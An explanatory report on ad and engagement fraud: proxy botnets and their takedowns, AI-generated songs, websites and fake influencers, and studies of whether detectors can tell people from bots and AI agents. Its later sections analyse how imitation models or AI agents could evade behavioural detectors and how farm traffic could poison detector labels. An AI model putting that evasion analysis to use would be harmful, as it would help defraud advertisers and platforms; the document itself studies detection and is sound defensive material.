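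Kimwolf's operators used it for ad fraud, account theft and bulk copying of websites, but it attracted attention for attacks that flooded websites with traffic until they went offline. Nokia's engineers had wondered why any proxy company would allow this, since the company may lose a device used in a conspicuous attack. It turned out that the attackers had broken in through the proxy companies' own service. Fake clicks create far less traffic, so a botnet used only for them would probably last longer before anyone investigated it.

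### What the takedowns achieved

On 19 March 2026, authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany seized the control systems of Kimwolf, Aisuru and two other botnets, which Krebs on Security (2026) says had infected more than three million devices between them. Most of those devices are still infected. Kimwolf itself has not come back, but Nokia, which took part in the operation, reported in June that Kimwolf had broken up into more than 20 competing botnets. Nokia also reported that the number of home devices taking part in attacks each day had risen over the year from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. The typical attack now uses 20,000 to 30,000 devices instead of hundreds of thousands, because the new groups compete for the same devices.

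The action against IPIDEA, a Chinese company and one of the largest residential proxy networks, targeted the proxy business itself. IPIDEA supplied app developers with ready-made code that turned a user's device into an exit point, and paid them per download. Google's analysis, quoted by SecurityWeek, found that many of these apps did not tell users about this. IPIDEA sold its addresses under 13 brand names, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red*. Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) quotes Google's researchers as saying that IPIDEA's code played a key part in adding devices to botnets including BADBOX 2.0, Aisuru and Kimwolf.

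In late January 2026, Google took legal action to seize IPIDEA's domains, removed hundreds of apps and said the number of available devices had fallen by millions. Lumen's measurements show that the effect was temporary. IPIDEA was running again within hours, at nearly half strength according to CyberScoop. For months afterward, its traffic was about a third lower than before and it had about a quarter fewer infected devices. In early July it grew past its old size, with close to 10 million addresses a day.

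On 2 July 2026 Google, the FBI, Lumen and others acted against NetNut, a network that Google estimates has at least 2 million devices, many of them smart TVs and streaming boxes. *Measuring the NetNut takedown* (2026), by Layer3 Intel, a company that sells proxy data, recorded about 1.2 million NetNut addresses an hour before the seizure and 99.9% fewer by 5 July. IPIDEA took five months to grow back, so a few days of low activity don't show that NetNut is finished. Layer3 Intel also found 28% of NetNut's recent addresses on sale through Bright Data in the following two weeks. Lumen often finds several operators' software on the same device, so some of those homes were probably already serving both companies before the takedown.

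Proxy companies recover quickly because they buy from one another. When Dutch police shut down the botnet behind a service called ASOCKS, Lumen saw the service's servers switch immediately to two other suppliers, and customers had almost no interruption. The botnet itself has not returned. Counts of these networks are also loose. The Dutch authorities cited 17 million addresses, while Lumen had been seeing between 100,000 and 200,000 a day.

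Some operators also learned from the raids. About a month after the IPIDEA action, a network that Lumen calls G3Proxy moved its control servers from the United States to China. Nokia found that the US share of proxy traffic fell sharply and stayed down, while Brazil and the rest of Latin America filled much of the gap. That may hurt fraudsters who fake American shoppers. But Google, Lumen and Nokia counted devices, addresses and attacks, not fake clicks, so the effect on click fraud is unknown.

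### Who pays for the proxies

Nokia cites analysts who estimate that the residential proxy market has grown in five years from under $100 million a year to between $2 billion and $3 billion. It attributes most of the growth to AI companies, which rent home addresses to collect training data from websites that restrict automated copying. Lumen has also seen AI companies use proxies to get around such limits. If Nokia is right, AI companies have already helped people who fake engagement, even without making their bots more convincing, by funding a much larger supply of addresses to hide behind. Nokia sells protection against these networks, and the market figures are rough.

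On a server connected with NetNut, Lumen found settings for Anthropic's Claude and scripts that suggested the operators were using AI models to write apps and help run the network.

It is much harder to say how much proxy traffic is fake engagement. Ali and colleagues looked at 5,409 connections that strangers sent through EarnApp devices the researchers ran themselves. TikTok, Instagram, shops and news sites were among the most common destinations. Half of the connections lasted less than about nine seconds, and the average one carried 63 kilobytes, which they took as a sign of page loading or bulk copying. That is too little data to watch a video properly, but enough for a like or a click on an ad.

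## How have fraud operations used AI so far?

Fraudsters could rent household internet addresses and hijack TV boxes without AI. The clearest evidence of what AI has added comes from a handful of operations that investigators, prosecutors or hackers have seen from the inside. In these cases AI mostly produced material, such as songs, websites and invented people, and sometimes helped a program find the ad on a page. Ordinary scripts did most of the clicking and playing.

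### Songs for bots to play

The best-documented case is that of Michael Smith, a North Carolina musician, because prosecutors obtained his emails. The indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (US Department of Justice, 2024), alleges that he opened thousands of accounts on music services such as Spotify and Apple Music and used them to play songs he owned nonstop on rented cloud computers. He automated the playback with macros, small pieces of code that repeat a fixed series of actions. Opening the accounts was laborious, so he paid people in the United States and abroad to fill in the forms.

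In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a summary of the business. He had 52 cloud accounts with 20 bot accounts on each, every bot could play about 636 songs a day, and he put the average royalty at half a cent:

52 × 20 × 636 × $0.005 = $3,307 a day,

or about $1.2 million a year. He did not start using AI music until a year later.

He turned to AI because he needed more songs. Music services notice when a few unknown songs collect hundreds of thousands of plays a day. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019. He first used a music publicist's catalogue, and later offered to inflate other musicians' streams for money or a share of their royalties, but neither brought in enough songs. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company, and a February 2019 contract promised him 1,000 to 10,000 songs a month. In return he would pay $2,000 a month or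 15% of their streaming revenue, whichever was more. At the minimum fee, each song cost between 20 cents and $2.

In February 2024 Smith boasted that his music had generated over 4 billion streams and $12 million since 2019. According to the indictment, he had hundreds of thousands of AI songs. If there were 200,000, each averaged about 20,000 plays, or fewer than three a day on each of four music services over five years. With only 200 songs, each would have averaged about 2,700 plays a day on each service.

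The songs did not have to be good. Smith gave them random titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to random artists such as "Calm Baseball". By August 2020 his supplier could add vocals, which prosecutors say made the scheme harder to detect. Several companies already suspected him by then. A distributor warned him in March 2018 that one of his songs fitted the usual pattern of streaming abuse, and in October it said it would remove his releases because several stores had reported him. In March 2019 a streaming service told another distributor that it believed he had committed fraud. Smith denied it each time and continued the scheme until 2024.

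Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud. He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, according to Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*, while the indictment had alleged more than $10 million. On 6 October 2026 a federal judge in New York sentenced him to 18 months in prison. Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years, according to Cooke (2026), in *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster*, who calls it the first conviction of a streaming fraudster in the United States. Denmark had already prosecuted one. The US Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026) quotes the US Attorney as saying that Smith "exploited super intelligence technology". That phrase doesn't fit the scheme's bots well, since according to the indictment they were "hard-coded"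 to play his music.

### Websites for bots to visit

People who fake ad clicks are similarly short of websites that carry ads, because they need new ones whenever an ad network blocks the old ones. AI can fill a replacement site with articles very cheaply.

Integral Ad Science's *Inside Genisys* describes an operation that used nearly 500 AI-generated web domains and more than 25 million phones and tablets. The devices' owners had installed apps that opened the websites in hidden browser windows. Media Marketing's *Google removed 115 apps in a major AI-driven ad fraud scheme* (2026) reports that the apps posed as simple tools such as QR-code scanners and PDF readers. Google worked with Integral Ad Science on the case, and MediaPost reports that Android's built-in security scanner now disables the apps even on phones that got them from outside Google's store.

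Integral Ad Science sells protection against ad fraud, so it benefits from reporting large numbers, but Google's removal of the apps supports its account. The company had seen the same trick with hidden browsers in an earlier scheme, Arcade, and attributes only the websites in Genisys to AI. Even with 500 sites, the 25 million devices averaged 50,000 per site, which would explain why the operators wanted so many sites.

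### How Fuyao finds an ad

In one operation, AI also helped with the clicking. *The Fuyao Enterprise*, a July 2026 report by Falé for the security company Bitsight, describes a botnet of Android TV boxes. Falé found it after registering an expired web domain that H96-brand boxes were still sending reports to. Many of the boxes were disguised as phones made by Samsung, Xiaomi and other companies. Clicks from phones earn more, and a phone is a more believable reading device than a cheap TV box.

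The boxes seem to have come with the fraud apps preinstalled. They fake ad clicks when the television is off and usually work as residential proxies when it is on. Falé told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that he thinks the operators alternate the two because ad fraud uses so much of the box's capacity that it could degrade the TV picture.

The operators own the websites that the boxes visit. Falé mapped 144 of them, on subjects such as finance, health and food, and expects there are more. The sites publish new articles every day, apparently written by AI. They show ads only to visitors that look like phones, so an inspector who opens one on an office computer sees no ads.

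Older click software usually finds an ad by reading the page's code, and it breaks when the site's layout changes. Fuyao instead combines text recognition with the labels that Android provides for screen readers. As a backup, it has a small image model trained to recognise 12 kinds of page element, such as buttons and the box of sponsored links that the ad network Taboola places on news sites. This model is far simpler than a chatbot and runs on the TV box itself.

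Scripts do the rest, and staff assemble each job by dragging blocks together in an editor based on Blockly, a Google tool best known for teaching children to program. Each job specifies a target website and fixed probabilities, such as the chance of clicking on an ad. Prepared routines also control scrolling and pauses for reading, and Falé does not describe any model trained on recordings of people. Of the roughly 166 script modules he collected, about 109 worked for only one website. An AI agent that could navigate any page would make most of those unnecessary. The savings came from the drag-and-drop editor rather than from AI. One of the developers wrote that a few highly skilled programmers could build the templates while less skilled staff did the remaining work.

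Falé found a lot of code for asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, where to click and where to go next, but nothing in the app used it. He concluded that the developers had tried something closer to an agent and dropped it.

Falé attributes Fuyao to a Chinese company, the Fengwo Group, based on shared web certificates, reused email addresses, internal files and patents that match the apps. On its website, the company claims to have more than 120,000 "AI digital humans" for hire as companions and customer-service staff. Falé suggests that they may be a harmless-sounding front, meant to keep attention off the botnet and its size.

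His estimate of the income assumes that each box makes ten clicks a day at $0.10 each and earns another $0.25 from ad views:

10 × $0.10 + $0.25 = $1.25 per device per day

$1.25 × 38,000 devices = $47,500 per day.

Only the 38,000 figure was measured, as a count of hardware addresses over 24 hours. It could be too high, because one box posing as several phones may report several addresses, or too low, because the expired domain received connections only from some older models of one brand. The $0.25 is an assumed price for a thousand views, so each box would have to show 1,000 ads a day. That is one every 86 seconds around the clock, but the fraud stops whenever someone turns on the television.

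The estimate also assumes that the operators get paid for all their traffic. Falé says that ad networks might reject 30% to 40% of it and that ads might fill only 70% of the available space. Together, these would reduce the estimate to between $20,000 and $23,000 a day, which is still a large income for a business whose customers bought the hardware.

### Remote control of a stranger's phone

Another botnet was picking out ads by their appearance before Fuyao. *Android.Phantom trojans are bundled with modded games and popular apps*, published by the antivirus company Doctor Web in January 2026 but dated 2025, describes a family of Android malware. Doctor Web found it in six games with more than 150,000 combined downloads in the phone maker Xiaomi's app store. The games were harmless until the developer added the malware in an update. Criminals also hid it in unofficial versions of Spotify,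 Netflix and other apps that unlock paid features. On one website that offers such apps, 16 of the 20 "Editor's Choice" picks contained it.

The main program has two modes. In one, it opens a website in a hidden browser and takes screenshots. A machine-learning model finds the ads in the screenshots, and the program taps them. In the other, the phone streams live video of the hidden browser to the attackers, who can tap, scroll and type on the page.

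This second mode lets a person do click-farm work on hijacked phones. Unlike a phone farm's operator, the worker has a different real phone and a different home or mobile IP address for each visit, and can respond to whatever appears on the page. Few of the checks from the earlier sections would catch a single visit, so platforms would have to look for many phones visiting the same sites.

Doctor Web does not say how often the attackers used remote control, and the controller could be another program instead of a person. At first the malware mostly ran in its automatic mode because the phones lacked a component needed for live video. Updates in mid-October supplied the component and added several simpler click programs, which used no machine learning and followed fixed scripts on particular sites. The attackers already had a working image model, so they presumably added the scripts because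 they were good enough for those sites.

### Invented people on real phones

Doublespeed, a San Francisco startup, promotes its customers' products through invented people on TikTok, and it advertises this openly, while most operators hide what they do. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* reported that AI generates the accounts and posts, and that a human does the last 5% as "touch up". Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, invested $1 million in the company. Doublespeed's founder, Zuhair Lakhani, announced the company in October 2025 as "our vc-backed bot farm to accelerate the dead internet".

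Most of what outsiders know about Doublespeed's operations comes from hacks. A hacker told 404 Media that he had reported a security flaw to the company on 31 October 2025 and still controlled more than 1,000 of its phones when the story appeared. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* describes a later break-in, in which someone tried to make the accounts post memes calling Andreessen Horowitz the "antichrist".

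IBTimes UK's *1,100 Phones, Zero Humans* reports that the first hack revealed about 1,100 phones and more than 400 TikTok accounts. About 200 of the accounts were promoting products, mostly without saying that the posts were ads. One of them, "Chloe Davis", had uploaded nearly 200 slideshows in which a middle-aged woman talked about her aches and pains, each ending with a picture of a massage roller. Some of the accounts that weren't advertising may have been "warming up", the company's term for building an ordinary-looking history before the advertising starts. TikTok responded by labelling the accounts as AI-generated.

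A slideshow about back pain is closer to hidden advertising than to fake engagement, because it is meant for real viewers. The comments that Doublespeed's AI writes are fake engagement, and both depend on the same phones. Doublespeed says on its site that its system copies natural use of physical devices so that posts "appear human" to the platforms' algorithms, which is also the purpose of the phones in any phone farm.

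AI replaces people who would otherwise have made the posts. Doublespeed claims, in a profile of the same name on the site of its investor, a16z speedrun, that one person can now do the work of a 30-person creator team that cost $40,000, for a tenth of the money. Its customers pay between $1,500 and $7,500 a month, according to Futurism's *Spam as Service*. Dellinger (2026), in *The New Meta for Silicon Valley Startups Is Nihilism*, wrote in July that the accounts still needed human input and that the company claimed a waiting list of about 6,000 businesses.

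### What a thousand actions cost

Fraud operations have used AI to make songs and slideshows while scripts do the clicking, and a rough cost comparison helps explain why. Suppose the job is 1,000 simple actions, each of which means opening a page and tapping one thing. Every method needs accounts or addresses, and these cost about the same in each case. Smith put $1.3 million on debit cards between 2020 and 2023, mainly to pay for his bots' subscriptions, which works out to about 33 cents per thousand streams over 4 billion streams. The methods differ in the cost of deciding where to tap.

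Using a script to make a bot's decisions costs almost nothing. The cheapest views that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found on X cost about six cents per thousand, and that price also had to cover the accounts, addresses and the seller's profit.

If a paid worker earns $1 an hour and takes ten seconds per action, a thousand actions take 2.8 hours and cost $2.80. The wage and time are assumptions, but the result is within the $0.10 to $5 per thousand that CAPTCHA-solving services charge, and some of those services apparently employ people.

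An AI agent has to look at the screen before each step. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text or image about the size of a short word. Suppose that an action takes three looks at 2,000 tokens each, and that the model costs $1 per million tokens. Then

1,000 × 3 × 2,000 = 6 million tokens, or $6.

These are also round numbers, not any company's list price. With a model at a tenth of that price, the agent would cost 60 cents, well below the worker, and with one at five times the price it would cost $30. Whether the worker or the agent is cheaper therefore depends on the model and the wage, but the script is cheapest in every case.

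| 1,000 of these | Bring in about | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Ad views | $0.25 | Falé's assumption for Fuyao |
| Music streams | $3 | Smith's own totals |
| Ad clicks | $100 | Falé's assumption for Fuyao |
| Comments | $93 to $287 | Surfshark's survey of list prices |

At $6 per thousand, an agent loses money on views and streams. For ad clicks, the agent would cost only 6% of the income, so a fraudster could afford one on sites where scripts fail or get caught. But a low-paid worker could do the same job, and so could a small image model like those in Fuyao and Android.Phantom. Those models run on the victims' devices, so they cost the operators nothing to use once trained.

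Cost may be why Fuyao's developers gave up on GPT-4o, although Falé gives no reason. If each page held five ads, a box would have to open 200 pages a day to show 1,000 ads. At $0.006 a page, an agent that chose every step would cost $1.20 a day, out of the $1.25 that the box earned. Paying for a large model only when the other methods can't find an ad would cost much less, but it would add little because the system already has a backup.

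Writing comments is a better use of a large model. If a worker takes a minute to read a post and write a comment, a thousand comments cost about $17 at the same wage of $1 an hour. An AI using 1,000 tokens per comment would write them for $1. The list price of comments covers either cost, but a seller who switched to AI could undercut the others.

AI is most clearly worth paying for when fraudsters can reuse its output many times. If Smith had 200,000 AI songs, each one earned about $60 in royalties and cost him at most $2 at the minimum fee, or $9 if he paid the full 15%. Thousands of bots can likewise visit the same AI-written website for as long as the ad network accepts it.

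Many fraudsters don't need AI, because crude fakes still earn money. In *I spent $220 on Google app ads*, Abe (2026) describes advertising a small puzzle app for two weeks. Google billed 56 installations. Of these, 33 came from phones that all behaved identically, opening the app once and spending no time on any screen. Most of these phones were running an old version of the app that Google's store no longer offered. Another seven installations came from countries Abe had not targeted. Thirteen were from real players, who cost about $17 each.

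## How much can a model learn from recordings of people clicking?

Fuyao's scripts scroll and pause in preset ways, which has been enough to make money. Where a site catches scripts, a fraudster can still hire people, and their activity could in principle be used to train a model that replaces them. Click-farm workers tap, swipe, hesitate and mistype all day on real phones. Software on the phones could log every touch, and a model trained on the logs might move, pause and tap like a person.

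A farm would gather this material fast. If 50 people work eight-hour shifts and take ten seconds over each action, they produce

50 × 8 × 3,600 ÷ 10 = 144,000 actions a day.

At $1 an hour, the wage in the cost comparison above, the workers also cost $400 a day. A model that replaced them perfectly could save at most that much, because the accounts, phones and addresses would cost the same.

HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection, says farm clicks are hard for any product to tell from genuine ones because real people make them on real devices. A model trained on recordings of those people might also be somewhat harder to detect. The recordings would have to come from farms with human workers. Most phone farms run on scripts, so a log of their taps would only teach a model to imitate another program.

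### Has anyone done this?

No click farm or other fraud operation is known to have trained a model on its workers' recorded input. In both operations that outsiders have seen from the inside, Fuyao and Android.Phantom, the trained model was used to find ads, not to imitate how people move.

This is weak evidence that no farm has trained such a model, because a farm that had would have no reason to advertise it. Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Turing Test on Screen* that click farms in general keep their evasion techniques secret and that defenders can only react.

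Sadeghpour (2023), in *Machine Learning-Based Defences Against Advanced ‘Session-Replay’ Web Bots*, studied bots that record a person's visit to a website and play it back. Sadeghpour built a prototype instead of searching server logs for real bots, arguing that defenders could not make timely progress otherwise. Replaying a recording takes no learning, but Sadeghpour also trained a generative model to produce synthetic sessions and used them to test a detector.

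Technology companies have begun to record people clicking for reasons unrelated to fraud. In April 2026 Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that logs its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models. Meta said that "our models need real examples of how people actually use" computers (Toohey, 2026, *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*). More than 1,500 workers signed a petition against it, and Meta then let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. Later in June it decided to pause the programme over security concerns, with no date for resuming (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech*).

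It is unclear whether Meta had trained any model on the logs by then. The logs were meant to teach agents to complete tasks, which is a different skill from moving like a person. An agent can learn from them which menu to open and still send the cursor there in a single jump.

### What a recording contains

A recording of a swipe is a list of points, each with the finger's horizontal and vertical position and the time. The phone's motion sensors can add how the handset tilted and shook. A recording of typing gives the times each key went down and came up. Neither records why the person did any of this. If a worker stops for four seconds, the log shows the gap but not whether she was reading, yawning or talking to a colleague.

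A generative model produces new examples that resemble those it learned from. Trained on swipes, it estimates how common different paths and speeds are, then generates new swipes in roughly those proportions. Language models do something similar with text, and few of their sentences are copied from their training data.

A learned imitation is harder to counter than a replay. A site can catch a replay by spotting the same path twice. It can also change its layout between visits, as Sadeghpour proposes, so that the recorded path no longer leads to the button. A model that produces a new path for each target avoids the first defence and may adapt to the second.

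However good the model is, it supplies only one of the signals described earlier, the way a person's hand moves to an ad. An operator still has to get a home internet address, an account history and an intention to buy from somewhere else, or fake them too.

### Building imitators to train detectors

Researchers have made artificial mouse movements both to beat detectors and to improve them. *BeCAPTCHA-Mouse* (Acien, Morales and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work that fooled reCAPTCHA v3 with mouse paths produced by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The paper aims to build a better detector, based on the observation that a hand speeds up, slows down and then makes a small correction near the button. The detector breaks the speed of a movement into a series of overlapping muscle impulses and uses these to judge whether a person made it.

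To train the detector, the researchers made realistic fake mouse paths, some with mathematical formulas and others with a generative adversarial network. In this kind of network, one model generates paths while a second learns to distinguish them from real ones, and the first is trained to produce paths that the second classifies as real. The full dataset contained 15,000 mouse paths, with the real ones coming from 58 people. The detector identified highly realistic fakes from a single movement with 93% accuracy on average.

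That figure is six years old and applies to the fakes of that time. The researchers' argument that training on more realistic fakes produces a stronger detector is more lasting. Anyone who can build an imitator from public recordings can also train a detector against it, so a new imitator gives a fraudster a lead only until defenders obtain examples of its output or build a similar one.

Typing followed the same pattern. *BeCAPTCHA-Type* (DeAlcala, Morales and colleagues, 2023) used a dataset of 136 million recorded keystrokes, so large stores of human input exist without any click farm. It found that detectors caught synthetic typing with high accuracy when they had plenty of labelled examples, but struggled when they had only a few.

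The newest result is similar. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) found that existing detectors classified the output of models trained on public human recordings as human. Detectors trained on that output scored about 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### AI agents on a phone

*Turing Test on Screen* tested how AI agents move when nobody has taught them to move like people. Zhu and colleagues recorded people and agents using 21 Chinese apps for social media, shopping, video, travel, and office work or learning. The four groups of people were young men, young women, the middle-aged and the elderly. The study used five agent set-ups, including one driven by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the recordings came from one model of phone, a Xiaomi Mi Max 2.

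The dataset contains 8,182 taps and 3,341 swipes made by people. The hypothetical farm of 50 workers would produce as many actions in under 40 minutes.

From each action the researchers calculated 24 features:

| What the features describe | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 | Median speed during the swipe |
| Acceleration | 4 | The push as the finger first moves |
| Straightness | 4 | Greatest distance from a straight line |
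| Shape and direction | 6 | Direct distance divided by length of path |
| Position and time | 5 | Where the finger lands |

Two standard kinds of trained detector classified unmodified agents' swipes correctly 98% to 100% of the time in every group of apps. They needed only five to ten of the 24 features to come close to 100%. In the social media apps, a swipe's greatest distance from a straight line was enough by itself for 99.7% accuracy, because the agents swiped in straight lines and people's fingers travel in arcs. A person's tap usually lasts 0.05 to 0.1 seconds, while the agents' taps lasted almost no time. Some agents also took 50 to 80 seconds to decide on each action.

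The test conditions favored the detectors. The agents didn't try to hide, the detectors had been trained on agents of the same kind, and the study used one phone model, while a real platform sees thousands. Young men also supplied 63% of the human actions, so the "human" pattern is largely theirs. Still, the study shows that an AI model doesn't learn human movement by learning to use an app, because its software sends each tap as a command, without any finger movement.

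When Zhu and colleagues made the agents imitate people, detection fell only partly, and one of the two trained detectors stayed above 94% accuracy.

### How close does the copy have to be?

Statistics sets a limit on how well any detector can do. Suppose that a platform sees equal numbers of human and machine sessions and has to label each one. The best possible detector assigns every session to whichever group produces that kind of session more often. Its accuracy is

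½ + ½ × total variation distance,

where the total variation distance is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far apart the two groups' behaviour is. At 0 the groups behave identically and the detector can only guess. At 1 they have nothing in common and it is always right.

Take one trait that appears in 30% of human sessions and 50% of machine sessions, with no other difference between them. It could be a very short pause before a tap. With a single yes-or-no trait, the distance is simply the gap between the two percentages, 0.2, so the best accuracy is

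½ + ½ × 0.2 = 60%.

Counting gives the same answer. Out of 100 human and 100 machine sessions, a detector that labels a session "machine" if it has the trait and "human" otherwise correctly classifies 70 human and 50 machine sessions, or 120 out of 200.

A detector that is right 60% of the time is nearly useless on one session but can be much more accurate over many. For example, it might look for a trait that appears in 30% of human sessions and 50% of machine sessions. If an account has 50 independent sessions, the trait will appear in about 15 of them for a human and 25 for a machine. The best rule is to call the account a machine if the trait appears in 20 or more sessions. This correctly classifies about 92% of human accounts and 94% of machine accounts, or 93% overall.

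Labelling 8% of real customers as machines would be intolerable, especially since most platforms have far more real accounts than fake ones. If the platform moves the cut-off and acts only at 25 sessions or more, it wrongly flags about one human account in 400 and still catches 56% of the machines.

One way a fraudster can avoid detection is to make the machine imitate people more closely. If the machine shows the trait in 32% of sessions instead of 50%, the best accuracy over 50 sessions is only about 56%. The platform would need roughly 4,600 sessions to get back to 93%, which takes two and a half years at five sessions a day. The number of sessions needed grows with the square of the improvement, so making the gap between the machine and people ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many.

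Operators can also use each account less, but they then need more accounts to deliver the same number of likes. The University of Cambridge team found that verifying a US phone number for a fake account costs 26 cents. The table assumes one like per session.

| Sessions per account | Best accuracy | Phone verification per 1,000 likes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $260 |
| 5 | 67% | $52 |
| 10 | 74% | $26 |
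| 50 | 93% | $5.20 |

Surfshark's survey found list prices of $10 to $25 for 1,000 likes, so a seller who got ten sessions from each account would lose money using US phone numbers. With Russian numbers, at 8 cents each, the cost would fall to $8. A model that imitates people imperfectly therefore raises the cost of each like but doesn't necessarily make the business unprofitable.

The 93% figure depends heavily on an account's sessions being independent of one another. Suppose the trait comes from using a trackpad, and 30% of people always use one. Then a real person's account shows the trait in every session or in none, and 50 human sessions carry no more information than one. A machine that varied from session to session could be detected by that variation, but one that kept to a single habit per account would be no easier to catch after 50 sessions than after the first. Real habits lie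 somewhere between these extremes.

The formula describes the best possible detector, and a real one may be much worse. A detector can use only the differences it has learned to look for, so a poor copy can pass for a long time if nobody has examples of it. But the distance covers everything the platform measures, not just movement. In an earlier test that Nilforushan and colleagues cite, detectors caught even replayed human cursor paths because of how the software delivered them to the browser.

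Zhu and colleagues reach the same limit using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure of the gap that is also zero only when the two groups behave identically. They show mathematically that, under idealised conditions, the gap shrinks to zero as an imitator draws on more and more human recordings. At that point, even the best detector can do no better than chance.

### Whose habits would the model copy?

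That proof assumes that the recordings come from the same population as the people the detector compares them with, but click-farm workers are not a random sample of a platform's users. Even if a model copied them perfectly, the distance between machine and human behaviour would fall only to the distance between farm workers and everyone else, so the model would be as easy to detect as the workers it replaced.

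In the example above, the trait might be leaving a page without scrolling, seen in 30% of ordinary visits and 50% of farm visits. Because the trait is in the farm's recordings, even a model that copied them perfectly would reproduce the 50%, and a detector would again reach 60% accuracy on one visit and 93% on fifty independent ones.

Click-farm workers who tap through hundreds of pages a day probably move faster and read less than casual readers, but no direct comparison has turned up. The closest work is *User Authentication and Identity Inconsistency Detection via Mouse-trajectory Similarity Measurement* (2023), which proposes to detect CAPTCHA farms, where paid workers solve puzzles for bots, by checking whether the mouse movements in a session match one person. Its experiments used recordings of 120 people from a university and ten office users, none of them farm workers. The method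 also needed an average of 18.5 seconds of meaningful mouse movement per sample, far more than a single click on an ad provides.

The small number of workers recorded may be the bigger giveaway. In Sadeghpour's recordings, one person's repeat visits to a page formed small clusters of similar mouse paths. If a model trained on 50 workers ran 5,000 accounts, each worker's habits would appear in about 100 of them, and a platform could notice the repetition by comparing accounts. An account that moved like a different person on every visit would also look odd, and the CAPTCHA study looks for this kind of mismatch.

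This argument holds only against a platform that looks for signs of click-farm work. A check for whether a human moved the cursor would pass a good copy of a farm worker, just as it passes the worker. The argument also doesn't apply to models trained on public datasets, which record volunteers and students, who probably behave more like ordinary users. It is still a reason to doubt that click farms own especially valuable data.

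Zhu and colleagues expect detection to shift from "whose hand is moving" to "whose brain is thinking". They suggest that future detectors will look for curiosity, distraction and indecision over longer stretches of use. Click-farm recordings would be a poor source of such behaviour because the workers are paid to finish quickly.

### What if detectors learn from farm traffic?

Farms could also corrupt the data used to train detectors. A detector needs examples marked "human" and "fake", but a platform rarely knows for certain which label a session deserves. If it marks sessions as human because they passed its existing checks, some will be farm sessions, and the detector will learn to treat farm behaviour as normal. An imitator trained on the farm's recordings would then match the behaviour the detector was trained to accept.

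We found no study of click-farm traffic labelled as human, but wrong labels do exist. Adalytics, which audits online advertising, examined the tags that Integral Ad Science provides to website owners. In its sample, the tags appeared to label bots as valid human traffic in 77% of visits when the bots did not identify themselves, and in 17% when they identified themselves and came from known data centres. Integral Ad Science's tools sometimes labelled the same visit as both human and bot. Bots are supposed to be easier to recognise than the paid workers in click farms.

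Even so, the effect on the "human" examples may be modest. Suppose that 500 of every 10,000 sessions are fake and that the platform marks 77% of those, or 385, as human. The "human" set then contains 9,500 real sessions and 385 fake ones, which is under 4% contamination. If the trait from the earlier example appears in 30% of real and 50% of fake sessions, its share in the contaminated set is

(0.30 × 9,500 + 0.50 × 385) ÷ 9,885 = 30.8%.

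The detector would still see a gap of 19 percentage points instead of 20. Real people drown out the farm.

This changes when farm traffic makes up most of a detector's data. On the fraudster's recipe site, 80% of the sessions marked human might come from the farm. The trait's share would then be 46%, and a detector that learned what is normal for that site would have only a four-point gap to detect. Platforms that compare a site with its own past are more exposed than those that compare it with the whole web.

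The set marked "fake" is affected more. In the example it holds only 115 of the 500 fakes, all of which existing checks already catch. A detector trained on them gets better at recognising crude bots but has no labelled examples of the good ones. If it then supplies the labels for the next round of training, the same gap persists. As DeAlcala and colleagues found with typing, a detector trained on few examples of a convincing fake has trouble recognising it, however many crude ones are in its training data.

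Platforms can get reliable labels by buying fake engagement, as Venugopalan and colleagues did with visits and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues did with likes and comments. A platform could likewise order sessions from a click farm, and it would know that every session it received was fake, whether a worker or a model trained on recordings of workers had produced it.

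## Can detectors catch AI agents that browse like people?

AI agents can get past many checks without imitating human mouse movements or typing, because they use real browsers and often run on their owner's computer. An agent that opens the recipe site and clicks on the shoe ad may have a household IP address and an ordinary copy of Chrome, so a detector has to look at how it uses the page. In studies published in 2026, researchers' detectors caught nearly every agent they had been trained on, but commercial tools have done much worse.

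### Detectors that know only people and bots

Most bot detectors choose between two labels, human and bot. An AI agent fits neither well, because it adapts to the page as a person would but clicks through a program. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (July 2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, a team based mainly at the Technical University of Munich, tested how such detectors classify agents. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Anthropic's Claude carried out tasks in Chrome, such as filling in a form, logging in to a site or following links on Wikipedia. Claude controlled the browser through Playwright, a program that developers use to test websites.

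The human examples came from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs with a mouse. Labelled recordings of real bots are hard to get, so the researchers simulated 5,000 bots by drawing values such as click length and typing speed from bell curves. About a third of these bots produced no mouse or keyboard activity, another third behaved crudely, and the rest were designed to overlap with human behavior.

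The team trained four standard types of detector on people and bots alone, and then tested them on the agents.

| Detector | Agents passed as human | Average "bot" score for agents (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 39.1% | 0.63 |
| SAINT, a neural network for tabular data | 34.5% | 0.63 |
| Random forest, many decision trees that vote | 30.0% | 0.55 |
| XGBoost, decision trees that correct one another | 0% | 0.90 |

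The simple network let through about 400 of the 1,025 sessions. A score of 0.63 is close to undecided, and the researchers warn that it doesn't show that agents behave like humans. The detector had no suitable label for agents. XGBoost caught every agent, partly because it relied on signs such as missing scroll events, which the agents happened to share with the simulated bots.

The researchers then trained three types of detector on data that included recorded agent sessions, with "agent" as a third label. They repeated the training ten times on different random samples, and no detector missed an agent in any run.

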